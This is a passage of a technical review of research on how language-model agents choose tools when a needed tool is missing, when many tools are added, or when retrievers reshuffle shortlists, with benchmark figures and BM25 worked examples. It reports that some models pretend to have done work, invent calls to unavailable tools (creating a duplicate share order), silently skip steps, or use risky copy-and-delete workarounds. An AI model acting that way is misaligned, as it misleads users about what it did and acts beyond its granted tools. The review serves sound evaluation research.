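*When2Call* (2025) turns this into a multiple-choice test with four options: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question, and a statement that the model can't answer. Every question requires something like live information or a database, so a direct answer is always made up. In the experiment by Paturi and colleagues, by contrast, the model was supposed to answer directly rather than decline. Training a model to decline whenever no tool fits could therefore improve its score on *When2Call* but make it worse at ordinary questions.

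BFCL tests missing tools in longer conversations. Its "missing function" category removes a tool on the turn when the user's request needs it, then returns it on the next turn. The same conversation also has a version where the tool is always available. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares the two versions to see whether a model behaves differently when the tool is missing. It checks whether the model tries to change something on the turn that needs the tool, for example by placing an order or moving a file, rather than only looking something up.

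The 223 pairs each contain a complete and an incomplete request. A tool is missing in 116 of the incomplete requests, and the user leaves out a necessary detail in the other 107. Across both kinds, GPT-5.4 acted on 83% of the complete requests and held back on 78% of the incomplete ones, the best balance among seven models. Five others held back on 57 to 67% of the incomplete requests, and the small model Gemma 4 E4B on 52%. When models held back, they asked for the missing detail or reported the missing tool in 86.5% of their replies. In another 5%, they continued as if they had done the work or knew the missing detail.

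The seven models tried to change something anyway on 343 of the turns with a missing tool, or about 42%. They called the missing tool in only five of these cases and used other tools in the rest. For example, a model without the tool for moving a file can get the same result by copying the file, checking the copy and deleting the original. Depending on the model, 14 to 24% of the attempts that Liu and Han could check reached the same result as the missing tool would have.

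Some of the remaining attempts weren't mistakes, because those requests also included work that the model could still do. For example, one user asked the model to lock the doors and set the parking brake when only the door-locking tool was missing.

Other models do invent calls to missing tools. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on the missing-function category and recorded whether each one ever told the user it couldn't do what they asked. The table shows some of the results next to BFCL's official accuracy.

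| Model | Said at some point that it couldn't do something | Official accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.5% | 52.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 49.5% | 63.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 37.0% | 69.5% |
| xLAM-2-70b | 17.0% | 76.5% |
| xLAM-2-8b | 10.0% | 73.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.5% | 42.0% |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 0.0% | 27.5% |

The xLAM and Hammer models have had special training in calling tools. An audit examined 78 conversations in which xLAM-2-8b never told the user that it couldn't do something. The model had called the missing tool in 92.3% of them. In one, a user wanted to buy shares while the tool for placing orders was missing. The model called that tool anyway, with the correct arguments. When the benchmark restored the tool on the next turn, the model called it again and created a duplicate order. A host that rejects calls to unlisted tools would have prevented the first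 order.

This audit is compatible with the five calls that Liu and Han found, because it covers one specialised model and only the conversations in which that model failed to decline, whereas Liu and Han tested seven general models. Whether a model invents calls therefore seems to depend heavily on its training. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues note that errors on *When2Call* differ between model families and don't show a general tendency to call too many tools.

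A model can also silently skip a step when the tool for it is missing. In another conversation from Zhao and colleagues, the user asks for a full tank of fuel and a running engine, but the tool for adding fuel is missing. Qwen3-8B starts the engine and doesn't mention the fuel. This is worse than an open refusal if the user assumes the tank is now full.

BFCL's official scores largely miss these differences because the benchmark does not score the turn on which the tool is missing. Its maintainers checked that turn for eight days in 2024, then decided to measure only whether the model performs correctly once the tool returns. As a result, GPT-5.4 ranks first in the comparison by Liu and Han but sixth of seven on the official score for the same conversations. When Liu and Han told it to act without asking questions, its official score rose by 16 points in the missing-tool category and 13.5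 points in the missing-detail category, but its decisions about when to act did not clearly improve.

Evaluations also differ on whether a substitute is a good response. *UniACE* (2026), which uses a language model to grade BFCL's missing-function conversations, accepts a valid workaround but treats an invented call, an unrelated tool or silence about the problem as an error. *AgentAbstain* (2026) requires the agent to say that it can't complete the task, and gives no credit for working around the gap. They differ partly because *AgentAbstain* applies this rule to tasks where the available tools cannot achieve the goal at all.

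If "search_email" disappears and the agent finds Ana's invoice with "search_files" instead, the workaround seems fine because the user has what they wanted. A workaround that changes something is riskier. An agent without a "move" tool might copy a file and delete the original, which could lose the file if the copy fails. The agent should probably ask before using a workaround like this, even if it would usually succeed.

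### Removing an option that the model rarely chooses

Removing an option tests consistency more directly when the model was unlikely to choose it. In the survey example from *Measuring the Machine*, deleting "not at all important" lowers "very important" from 84% to 75% and raises "not very important" from 7% to 15%. The odds between these two answers fall from 12:1 to 5:1, a factor of 2.4, or 0.88 nats.

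The other two answers had 91% of the probability between them, so the deleted answer had at most 9%. If the odds had stayed at 12 to 1, "very important" would have had between 84% and 92% after the deletion, and "not very important" no more than 7.7%. Regularity alone would allow "not very important" to rise to 15%, because it could gain most of the deleted answer's share. Only the fall in "very important" violates regularity.

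These figures illustrate a pattern seen in work on Google models from 2022 that are no longer available, and the thesis says only that probabilities "might" change this way. But the size of the change is plausible for a general language model, since it falls within the 0.70 to 1.10 nats that Rajput and colleagues measured when they added one option for Qwen3.5-4B-Base.

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, tested how models' rankings change when an option is removed, using 1,140 exam questions. They asked five models to rank four possible answers, removed one answer and asked for a new ranking. A model with consistent preferences would keep the other three answers in the same order no matter which one was removed. GPT-4o's two rankings had a similarity of about 80% when they removed a wrong answer and 66% when they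 removed the right one. The other four models scored lower in both cases.

Two random orders of three answers would have a similarity of roughly 70% on this scale, so these percentages are weaker evidence of stability than they appear. Llama 3 70B scored only 65 to 67% after a wrong answer was removed. That is surprisingly low for a model that ranked the right answer first on 72% of the questions, so something besides unstable preferences may have affected the scores. The experiment is better evidence that removing an answer changes rankings than of how often it does.

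### An added tool that corrects a mistake

A new tool sometimes improves an agent's other choices. In *AT-AT*, Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses records of an agent's past runs to improve the agent's tools. They tested it partly on simulated customer service for a phone company, with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

In one task, a customer has no mobile data because one of three phone lines on the account has used up its allowance. The original tools let the agent look up the customer by phone number, but this returns all three lines without marking which one has that number. In the failed run the researchers describe, the agent checked the first line and overlooked that its number didn't match. It turned on roaming for this wrong line, saw that it had used only 3.2 of its 5 GB, and transferred the customer to a human.

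Ravichandran and colleagues' system added a tool, "get_line_by_phone", which finds the right line directly from a phone number. With this tool, the agent found that the customer had used 15.1 of 15 GB, and it added 2 GB of data. The tools for adding data and for transferring a customer were available in both runs, so the new tool led the agent to switch from transferring the customer to adding data. If each step is treated as a separate choice, this switch breaks contraction consistency, but it is justified because the new tool gave the agent information it needed.

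The agent picked the right line in all five trials with the new tool. In the comparison runs, where the system could edit only tool descriptions, the agent stopped at the wrong line in 7 of 30 trials. The difference is only weak evidence that the new tool helped, because an agent that still failed at that rate would get five successes in a row by chance about 26% of the time.

The system also changed several other tools, for example by making the data-usage tool report how much data was left. The researchers doubt that these changes explain the difference, because agents in the comparison runs recognised the problem when they checked the right line. But the researchers did not test the new lookup tool on its own.

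The full set of changes raised the share of phone-company tasks that GPT-4.1 completed from 29.5% to 36.8%, a statistically significant gain with 30 trials per task. When the researchers repeated the process with five different models as agents, average completion on these tasks went from 41.4% to 40.7%, a difference well within noise.

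## Experiments that enlarge the whole toolset

Connecting one server can add dozens of tools to an agent's list. Several groups have given models similar tasks with a short list and then with a much longer one. They mostly report average accuracy at each length, which shows little about whether individual choices stayed the same.

### Accuracy on longer lists

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, tested the model Qwen3.6-plus on tools from ToolBench, a public benchmark built on real web services. When shown every tool in the list, the model picked the right one in 92.4% of cases with 15 tools and 78.2% with 640. The added tools came from the same collection as the right ones, so some probably resembled the right ones.

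These researchers, most of whom work at Alibaba Cloud, built a system that connects agents to the company's services. In another measurement, the share of requests on which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as the list grew. If the requests were the same throughout, this increase violates regularity, because calling no tool was already an option when the list was short.

Irrelevant tools seem to do less harm, at least with stronger models. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested gateways, programs that collect the tools of many MCP servers and pass them on to an agent. Four of the gateways show the agent every tool. The researchers gave agents 150 ordinary tasks in finance, travel and customer management, then added up to 1,500 real tool definitions, after using a language model to exclude any server whose tools overlapped with the task's subject.

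| Gateway | GPT-5.1, none added | GPT-5.1, 1,500 added | GPT-5.4, none added | GPT-5.4, 1,500 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agentgateway | 73.3% | 72.0% | 86.7% | 87.3% |
| AgentCore | 78.0% | 69.3% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Lunar | 74.7% | 62.7% | 89.3% | 78.0% |
| LiteLLM | 75.3% | 57.3% | 87.3% | 82.7% |
| Average | 75.3% | 65.3% | 87.2% | 83.3% |

With 500 added tools, the averages had barely changed, at 75.0% and 87.2%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the gateways differ by four or five points even with no tools added, so the small changes in the table may be noise. LiteLLM's 18-point drop is less likely to be noise.

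Three other gateways in the study hide the catalogue behind a search function, so the added tools reach the model only if a search returns them. Using GPT-5.4, they averaged 85.1% with no added tools and 85.6% with 1,500. This suggests that the losses in the table came from putting the tool definitions in the prompt.

Zheng and colleagues also ran a smaller, exploratory test with GPT-5.1 on tasks involving code repositories, web browsing and maps. Agentgateway's success rate was 52.3% with 158 unrelated tools, 52.0% with 254 and 54.0% with 358. This is consistent with the main test, where the average loss appeared only somewhere above 500 added tools.

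Some newer models also lose little accuracy. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, only the tools that each request needed. They then added tools from unrelated domains to bring the list to 128. Accuracy fell by 2.3% on average, less than one of the 31 requests per model. When the same models called tools by writing short Python programs, accuracy rose by 5.5 points with the longer list. Unrelated tools can't have supplied the missing answers, so chance probably has a fair effect on averages over so few requests. None of these experiments tested the still newer GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

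One of the steepest declines comes from an experiment in which the model doesn't choose tools. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test in which software runs every tool on the list and puts all the outputs in the prompt, and the model has to work out the answer from them. In one question, the model must find the value of 12 units of a product in another currency, less a prepaid amount. The useful lines give the price, the exchange rate and a calculation, while an added tool called "TorqueIndex" returns the number 79.50.

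Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 67.7% to 50.8% as invented tools of this kind lengthened the list from 15 tools to 120. The accuracy of a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 44.6% with 30 tools to 34.5% with 240. These results show that irrelevant tool outputs can distract a small model, but they don't measure errors in choosing a tool.

### When the list no longer fits

A model's context window limits how many tokens it can take in, and a long enough tool list exceeds it. Rai (2026) ran into this limit with Qwen3.8-27B in *Beyond Plain MCP*. The agent had ten tasks in a simulated workplace with 42 tools, and Rai added real tools from a public catalogue to make lists of 200 and 2,000.

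| Tools in the catalogue | All definitions shown | Code mode | A small model picks tools for code mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 9 of 10 tasks, 16,000 tokens each | 10 of 10, 4,100 tokens | 10 of 10, 5,000 tokens |
| 200 | 8 of 10, 148,000 tokens | 10 of 10, 7,800 tokens | 10 of 10, 15,200 tokens |
| 2,000 | None, list too long | 9 of 10, 11,900 tokens | 9 of 10, 31,000 tokens |

The number of completed tasks fell by only one, from nine to eight, and in an earlier round the agent completed nine with both 42 and 200 tools. At 2,000 tools, an overflow prevented the agent from running. The theory of consistent choice assumes that an agent chooses something from every list, so this failure is different from an inconsistent choice.

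Code mode avoids the overflow by giving the agent just two tools. One searches the catalogue and returns short Python descriptions of matching tools. The other runs a program the agent writes using those tools, so intermediate results don't have to pass through the model. In the last column of the table, a small model chooses the tools before the agent starts. It picks from the results of a semantic search, so it can't choose a tool that the search missed.

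Those misses were common in the larger catalogues. The search's recall, the share of needed tools it found, was 0.65 with 200 tools and 0.44 with 2,000. When a needed tool was missing, the agent had to search the full catalogue itself and could then ask for more tools at most twice. An earlier version allowed unlimited requests, and some tasks reached 23 calls and 900,000 tokens. With 2,000 tools, that version completed four of ten tasks and took 223 seconds on average, compared with nine tasks and 16 seconds after Rai added the limit. Even with the limit, picking tools in advance was no more successful than code mode alone and used more tokens.

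The number of tools that fit depends heavily on how long their definitions are and how the model divides text into tokens. The irrelevant tools in *GatewayBench* used about 150 tokens each with GPT-5.4. Alibaba's networking tools used roughly 450 each with GPT-5.2 and 1,300 with Qwen-Plus. Alibaba's security service alone has 921 tools, but Li and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.2 has room for about 270 of the company's tools, Claude Opus 4.5 for 125 and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 98.

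Retrieval was already an established solution to this problem when Gan and Sun proposed it for MCP in *RAG-MCP* (2025). With 640 ToolBench tools, every retrieval method the Alibaba researchers tried, including their own, led to better tool choices than showing the full list.

### Why longer lists cause errors

A longer list contains more text and more tools. It is also more likely to include look-alikes, tools that resemble the right one, and the added tools may change the right tool's position. Any of these changes could cause an error, and they tend to happen together. Suppose that for a given request, one tool in 200 is a look-alike. A list of 15 random tools then has about a 7% chance of containing at least one, while a list of 640 has about a 96% chance.

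The added tools can also be wrong for different reasons. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) uses a set of 100 invented tools that includes near-duplicates, such as "search_emails" and "search_email_ids", and tools that fit the subject but do the wrong thing, such as creating an event when the user wants to update one. Some can't be used yet, such as an update tool that needs an event number the agent hasn't looked up. Others come from unrelated fields. An experiment that adds tools at random from a catalogue will include an unknown mix of these types.

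Comparisons that change fewer things at once help to separate the causes.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or 640 ToolBench tools | Length, number of tools, probably look-alikes and positions | The source of the tools |
| 0 or 1,500 irrelevant tools in *GatewayBench* | Length, number of tools, possibly positions | Look-alikes, which the filter tries to exclude |
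| Four random or four look-alike tools in *Mem2ActBench* | Similarity to the right tool | Number of tools |
| Chen's move of the right tool to the top | Positions | The tools and their definitions |
| Unrelated labels added after two fixed options, by Rajput and colleagues | Number of options and, slightly, length | Positions of the two original options |
| Shorter definitions for some tools, by Zhang and colleagues | Length | Which tools the model can call |

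The last of these comparisons comes closest to testing length alone. Zhang and colleagues removed introductions and parameter explanations from most tool definitions but left every tool available. On 40 stock-trading tasks, Qwen3-4B completed 40.8% with full definitions. When 20 tools chosen at random kept their full definitions, it averaged 41.7% over three runs, so shortening the rest had no visible effect. However, the three runs ranged from 32.5% to 50.0%, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Choosing the 20 tools by how much their past outputs had supported the model's answers raised completion to 47.5%.

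Prompt length also can't fully explain the small model's losses in the test where software ran every tool. With 120 tools, its prompts were only about 1,800 tokens long, while GPT-5.4 lost about four points in *GatewayBench* with prompts more than a hundred times as long. The models differ greatly in ability, but the kind of text added to the prompts also differed. In the small model's test, it consisted of plausible numbers that the model could mistake for part of the answer, while in *GatewayBench* it described tools for unrelated work.

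Li and colleagues provide some evidence on look-alikes by varying the length of a shortlist drawn from 3,616 Alibaba tools. When they extended it from the 15 best matches to the 50 best, the share of requests with the right choice fell from 81.4% to about 80%. The 35 extra tools were the next-closest matches, so even adding fairly similar tools reduced accuracy only slightly here. Most of the errors already occurred with the shortlist of 15.

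The order of tools in the list may explain part of the difference between gateways. LiteLLM and Lunar, which had the largest average losses in the table, sort tools by server name, which can place irrelevant tools between the ones a task needs. But AgentCore lost the most, at 12 points, when Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw, a different host program. Running the same gateway with the added tools at the end of the list, and again with them mixed in with the others, would settle the question.

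When small models chose the wrong tool from a short list, Chen found that in 80% of cases they had still directed more attention to the right tool's definition than to any other, compared with 21% expected by chance. Attention here measures how strongly each part of the input feeds into the model's next word. The result gives little support to the common explanation that models make errors on long lists because they fail to notice the right tool, though attention may be spread differently over several hundred tools.

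### What average accuracy hides

As in the earlier hypothetical test of 100 requests, new successes can offset new failures. An agent that is right on 90 of 100 requests with each list may be right on only 80 with both lists, on 10 only with the first, and on 10 only with the second.

The two accuracy figures do limit how many requests can have changed. Let a be the accuracy before the change and b the accuracy after it, both as fractions. Every newly lost request was right before and is wrong afterwards, so the share of lost requests is

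at least max(0, a − b) and at most min(a, 1 − b).

The share of newly won requests equals the share lost plus b − a. If each pair of published figures covers the same requests, this formula gives very different limits.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Newly lost | Newly won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 640 ToolBench tools, Qwen3.6-plus | 92.4% → 78.2% | 14.2–21.8% | 0–7.6% |
| 0 to 1,500 added tools, LiteLLM, GPT-5.1 | 75.3% → 57.3% | 18.0–42.7% | 0–24.7% |
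| 0 to 1,500 added tools, agentgateway, GPT-5.4 | 86.7% → 87.3% | 0–12.7% | 0.6–13.3% |
| 158 to 358 added tools, agentgateway, GPT-5.1 | 52.3% → 54.0% | 0–46.0% | 1.7–47.7% |

In the last row, where the gateway seemed almost unaffected, the flat average is compatible with losing anywhere from none of the tasks to nearly half of them. A flat average leaves room for little turnover when accuracy is high both before and after, but it is almost no evidence of stability when accuracy is close to 50%.

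Many of a model's choices can change while its accuracy stays nearly the same, at least when the options are reordered. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave several models 1,700 multiple-choice exam questions, then reversed the order of the options. A newer version of Jev, the commercial model that assigns probabilities to options, lost 113 correct answers and gained 120. It also switched from one wrong answer to another on 176 questions. In total, its choice changed on 409 questions, or 24%, while its accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 56 correct answers and gained 62.

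Some turnover of this kind is run-to-run noise, which the researchers measured by asking each question eight times in the original order. Jev gave at least one wrong answer on about 9% of the questions it had first answered correctly. When the order varied across eight runs, the figure was 27 to 28%. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the rates were 42% and 48%, so most of its instability would have appeared without any reordering. Comparing a single run before the change with a single run after it wouldn't distinguish Jev's sensitivity to order from GLM-5.3-Flash's run-to-run noise.

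Accuracy can also fall because the set of requests being counted changes, even if the model repeats every earlier correct choice. With a shortlist of five Alibaba tools, the right tool was present for 86.4% of requests, and the model picked it in 87.6% of those. With a shortlist of 15, the right tool was present for 98.2% of requests, and the model picked it in 82.9% of those. The share of all requests with the right choice rose from 75.7% to 81.4%. These figures would result if the model kept every correct choice and got about half of the newly included requests right, so the drop doesn't show that the ten extra tools caused errors. The newly included requests were presumably harder, since the right tool hadn't ranked among the first five.

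### What paired results would add

Experimenters could avoid these ambiguities by publishing the agent's choice for every request on both lists. Readers could then count the lost and won requests directly. They could also judge more accurately whether a change in the average is larger than chance. With L lost and W won among n independent requests, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

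√(L + W − (L − W)²/n) / n.

For 100 requests, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 4.5 percentage points if enlarging the toolset makes 10 correct choices wrong and 10 wrong choices correct, but only 1.4 points if it changes one in each direction. So two experiments with the same average accuracies can differ a lot in how firmly they rule out a real loss.

Which tool the agent chose matters as much as whether the choice was right. Suppose a deterministic agent gets 10 requests wrong that it got right before someone added irrelevant tools. It called an added tool on six of them, switched to a different original tool on three, and called nothing on one. Contraction consistency allows the first six errors but not the other four, if "no call" counts as an option.

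Requests that the agent gets right only after the addition are violations too. An irrelevant tool can't be the right choice, so the agent must have switched to an option it had passed over before. In the example with 10 requests lost and 10 won, at least 10 choices are therefore inconsistent, even if every lost request went to an added tool. Users may welcome these corrections, but a developer can't count on them lasting when the list changes again.

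Tool choices are harder to compare when agents take several steps. *GatewayBench* checks whether a task ended in the right state, and an agent can reach that state after a poor first call or miss it after a good one. To compare the choices themselves, an experimenter would have to run the agent with each tool list from the same point in a task and record its next call.

### Questions with four options and with 32

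One published comparison, by Song and colleagues, measures stability at different list lengths. It used 125 legal exam questions each with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, and presented every question in eight orders. The two versions of Jev changed their choice at least once on 21 to 22% of the four-option questions and on 68 to 74% of the 32-option questions. All six general language models were also less stable on the 32-option questions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed its choice on 65% of them, and GLM-5.3-Flash on 98%.

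The researchers caution that the groups contain different questions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of adding options. The questions with more options may be harder. In another part of their study, among questions with ten options, Jev changed its choice on 28 to 30% of the easy ones and 65 to 67% of the hard ones, a gap nearly as large as the one between four and 32 options. Across questions with four to ten options, Jev's instability didn't rise steadily with the number of options.

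A cleaner test would remove wrong options from the 32-option questions until four remained, then compare answers to the same questions at each length. Rajput and colleagues did the reverse, adding labels to fixed questions, and found that the odds shifted further each time the list doubled. An equivalent test for tools would keep the requests fixed and lengthen the list by adding new tools at the end, leaving the existing tools in the same order.

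## Tool-retrieval benchmarks and what new tools do to a shortlist

Adding new tools at the end of a list keeps the old ones in place only if the model receives the whole list. If a retriever shortlists tools first, a new tool can displace an old one from the shortlist before the model chooses. Most of the evidence about retrievers comes from benchmarks whose tool catalogue never changes.

### How researchers test tool retrieval

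A retrieval benchmark has a catalogue of tools, a set of requests and a record of the tools each request needs. The retriever ranks the catalogue for each request, and the first k tools form the shortlist. Recall at k is the share of needed tools that are on the shortlist, averaged over all requests. If finding Ana's invoice requires "search_email" and "read_pdf", and a shortlist of ten includes "search_email" but not "read_pdf", recall at 10 is one half for that request. Completeness at k is the share of requests for which every needed tool is on the shortlist, so this request scores zero. Another common measure, nDCG at k, gives more credit for needed tools near the top.

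Many later benchmarks draw on ToolBench, released in 2023. It was a test of agents more than of retrievers, and it came with about ten preselected tools for each task. *ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer version, StableToolBench, which has 16,464 functions from RapidAPI, a marketplace for web services. Its 765 test requests need 2.35 calls on average.

*Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ToolRet, a benchmark for the retrieval step. It merges more than 30 datasets into 7,615 requests and a catalogue of 43,215 tools, most of them web services. Retrievers that do well at finding documents did badly at finding tools, and the best one scored 33.8 out of 100 on nDCG at 10. For requests that needed web services, BM25, a standard word-matching method, found 25% of the needed services in its top ten results. It found all of them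 for only 15% of these requests.

One reason is that requests and tool definitions share few words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in ToolRet was 0.06, compared with 0.11 to 0.34 in well-known document benchmarks. The definition of "search_email", for example, shares only the word "the" with "find the invoice Ana sent last week". Shi and colleagues also point out that most retrievers were trained on document searches, a different task.

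Agents seem to complete fewer tasks when retrieval is poor. In a pilot test on ToolBench, agents did substantially worse with retrieved tools than with preselected ones, and better retrieval went together with more completed tasks. Training retrievers on over 200,000 tool examples improved both retrieval and task completion. A retrieved list can lack a needed tool, and it can also contain more look-alikes than a preselected list. The pilot doesn't separate these two possible causes.

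Newer results suggest that ToolRet's labels make retrievers look worse than they are. In *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to split 7,360 ToolRet requests into steps and, with fuller tool descriptions, look for other tools that could do each step. They found at least one equivalent tool for 67.9% of the steps. The original labels count these tools as wrong. Giving credit for them raised the nDCG of eight ordinary retrievers by 5 to 7 points on average. With that credit, the best retriever in the comparison, which had special training on tools, scored between 51 and 60 on the benchmark's three parts.

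The correction also reduced the advantage of special training, from 6.4 to 4.5 points for a small retriever and from 7.2 to 3.8 for a larger one. These figures may be somewhat off, because no human checked the equivalents and all the candidates came from one retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-4B. On one of the three parts, that retriever and two related models gained 9 to 10 points from the new labels, while the other ordinary retrievers gained 4 to 7.

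### The same requests with 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tools

Dai and colleagues ran one of the few tests that vary the size of the catalogue. The model writes its own search queries, gets five tool definitions per search, can search up to eight times and then names the tools it would use. Their method, ToolSearcher, rewards a model during training for searches that turn up a needed tool for the first time. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of needed tools that the model named with the share of named tools that were needed. All three rows use the small model Qwen3-4B.

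| Method | 4,000 tools | 8,000 tools | 16,000 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 0.573 | 0.520 | 0.408 |
| Search-R1, an earlier training method | 0.696 | 0.639 | 0.505 |
| ToolSearcher | 0.700 | 0.651 | 0.531 |

Training raised the scores at every catalogue size, but they still fell as the catalogue grew. The smaller catalogues presumably contained all 1,125 tools that the requests need, since Dai and colleagues rejected a catalogue of 1,000 as too small to hold them. So the drop probably comes from the added tools. But some of it may come from the scoring. A catalogue of 16,000 tools has more equivalent tools that aren't labelled as correct than one of 4,000, and a model that picks one loses points even though the tool would have worked.

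An agent's searches and its final choice of tools can fail separately. Before ToolSearcher training, Qwen2.5-7B's searches of the full catalogue returned 72% of the needed tools, but the model named only 11% of them in its answer. After training, the searches returned 68% and the model named 51%, so a developer who measured only the searches would have concluded that the system had become slightly worse.

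Increasing the number of tools returned per search from five to 20 raised ToolSearcher's F1 with Qwen3-4B slightly, from 0.531 to 0.540, but returning 40 lowered it to 0.412. Dai and colleagues suggest that the larger set contains more distracting tools. Another possible cause is their limit of 4,096 tokens on the results of each search. At ToolRet's average of 175 tokens per definition, 20 tools fit within this limit but 40 don't.

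### How a new tool pushes an old one off the shortlist

Suppose a retriever scores each tool using only the request and that tool, then returns the five highest-scoring tools. A user asks for Ana's invoice before and after someone adds "create_invoice" to the catalogue below. The scores are invented.

| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_invoices (0.82) | search_invoices (0.82) |
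| 2 | list_invoices (0.79) | list_invoices (0.79) |
| 3 | search_files (0.74) | **create_invoice (0.77)** |
| 4 | search_contacts (0.70) | search_files (0.74) |
| 5 | search_email (0.68) | search_contacts (0.70) |
| *Cut-off* | | |
| 6 | search_calendar (0.61) | search_email (0.68) |

The old tools keep their scores and relative order, but "search_email" is now sixth, so it isn't passed to the selector. The new tool can't find an invoice that someone else sent, but it pushes "search_email" out with any score above 0.68, whether it ranks first or fifth.

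A tool in place r stays on a shortlist of k as long as no more than k − r new tools score higher. On a shortlist of five, one higher-scoring tool is enough to remove the fifth tool, while removing the first takes five. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) reports rankings from a catalogue of 370 functions. BM25 put the right function first for 78 of 120 requests, between second and fifth for 23, and lower for the other 19. A single new tool could therefore push the right one off a shortlist of five only for those of the 23 requests where it ranked fifth. A new server with five closely matching tools could do so for any of the 101 requests where the right function was in the top five. The risk grows further if someone adds near-copies over several rounds.

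Displacement can make an agent inconsistent even if both of its stages are consistent. In the example, the retriever satisfies contraction consistency because any tool that makes the shortlist from a large catalogue also makes it from a smaller one. Suppose the selector is also consistent, always ranking "search_email" first and "search_files" second. The agent then picks "search_email" before the addition and "search_files" after it, because "search_email" is no longer on the shortlist. This switch between old tools violates contraction consistency, and no improvement to the selector would prevent it.

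Removing a tool has the reverse effect. Deleting "create_invoice" puts "search_email" back on the shortlist, so cleaning up a catalogue can change an agent's choices even if the agent never called the deleted tools.

Requests that need several tools are at greater risk, since losing any one of them from the shortlist can make the task impossible. A new tool that is equivalent to the one it replaces does no harm, but a benchmark with one labelled answer per request would still record a loss.

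### Why BM25 can reorder old tools

The example assumed that adding a tool doesn't change the other tools' scores. *Tool Retrieval Bridge* (2026) describes two main families of retriever. Dense retrievers turn the request and each tool into lists of numbers, then measure the angle between the request's list and each tool's list. If the retriever processes each tool separately, a new tool can't change an old tool's score. BM25 and similar methods use statistics about words, some of which describe the whole catalogue.

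A common version of BM25 adds up a score for each word w of the request that appears in the tool's text:

score(t) = Σ IDF(w) · f(w, t) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(w, t) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |t| / L)],

IDF(w) = ln(1 + (M − n(w) + 0.5) / (n(w) + 0.5)).

Here f(w, t) is the number of times the word w appears in tool t, and |t| is the length of the tool's text. The constants k₁ and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. The other three quantities depend on the catalogue. M is the number of tools, n(w) is the number of tools that contain the word, and L is the average length of a tool's text. IDF gives rare words more weight because a word that appears in few tools better distinguishes between them.

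Suppose a user asks for "the email with Ana's invoice". The definition of "search_email" contains "email" once, and the definition of "search_accounts" contains "invoice" once. Both definitions are 50 words long and contain no other word that counts toward a match. The user then connects a calendar service with ten tools, each with a 100-word definition that mentions a guest's email address.

| | Before | After |
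|---|---|---|
| Tools in the catalogue | 100 | 110 |
| Tools that contain "email" | 2 | 12 |
| Tools that contain "invoice" | 4 | 4 |
| Average length in words | 50 | 54.5 |
| Score of search_email | 3.70 | 2.26 |
| Score of search_accounts | 3.11 | 3.32 |
| Score of each calendar tool | not in the catalogue | 1.63 |

The two old tools have swapped ranks. "Email" used to be the rarer word and is now the more common one, so matching it counts for less. If the shortlist had room for only one of the two, it would now include "search_accounts" instead of "search_email", even though none of the calendar tools scored high enough to make the shortlist. A developer comparing the old and new shortlists would find no calendar tools on either and might not suspect that the calendar service caused the change.

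A change in the average definition length can also reverse the order of two tools. With the usual constants, a 40-word definition that contains a request word once ranks above a 100-word definition that contains it twice only if the average is below 60 words. A new server with long definitions could raise the average above 60 and put the longer definition first.

These effects shrink as the catalogue grows. In a catalogue of 10,000 tools, 200 of which contain "email", the ten calendar tools would lower the word's weight by only about 0.05. A developer can also stop the weights from changing by calculating the word statistics once, from a fixed collection of tools, and reusing them. The old tools then keep their order, though new ones can still push them past the cut-off.

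### Correcting success for chance

A longer shortlist is less likely to leave out the right tool, but this is partly luck. If five tools in a catalogue of 50 could do a job, 30 tools drawn at random would include at least one of them 99% of the time. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, proposed a measure that takes this into account, which they call bits over random:

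BoR = log₂(observed success / random success).

Success means that at least one suitable tool is on the shortlist. With N tools in the catalogue, K on the shortlist and R suitable ones, a random shortlist succeeds with probability 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If only one tool is suitable, this is K/N. Each bit represents a doubling of the retriever's success rate relative to chance.

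In the catalogue of 370 functions, a BM25 shortlist of five contained the right function for 84.2% of requests. A random shortlist of five would contain it for 5/370, or 1.35%, so the ratio is about 62 and the measure is log₂ 62, or 6.0 bits. With a shortlist of 50, success rises to 90.8%, but random success rises to 13.5%, which leaves 2.7 bits. The measure doesn't include the tokens that the 45 extra tools use or the wrong choices they cause, and whether the 6.6-point gain justifies the longer shortlist depends on both.

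The measure is also a poor guide to what happens when a catalogue grows. Suppose the 370 functions become 740 and the shortlist of five now contains the right one for only 60% of requests. A random shortlist is half as likely as before to contain the right function, so the measure rises by about half a bit. The retriever beats chance by a wider margin, but many users no longer get the tool they need.

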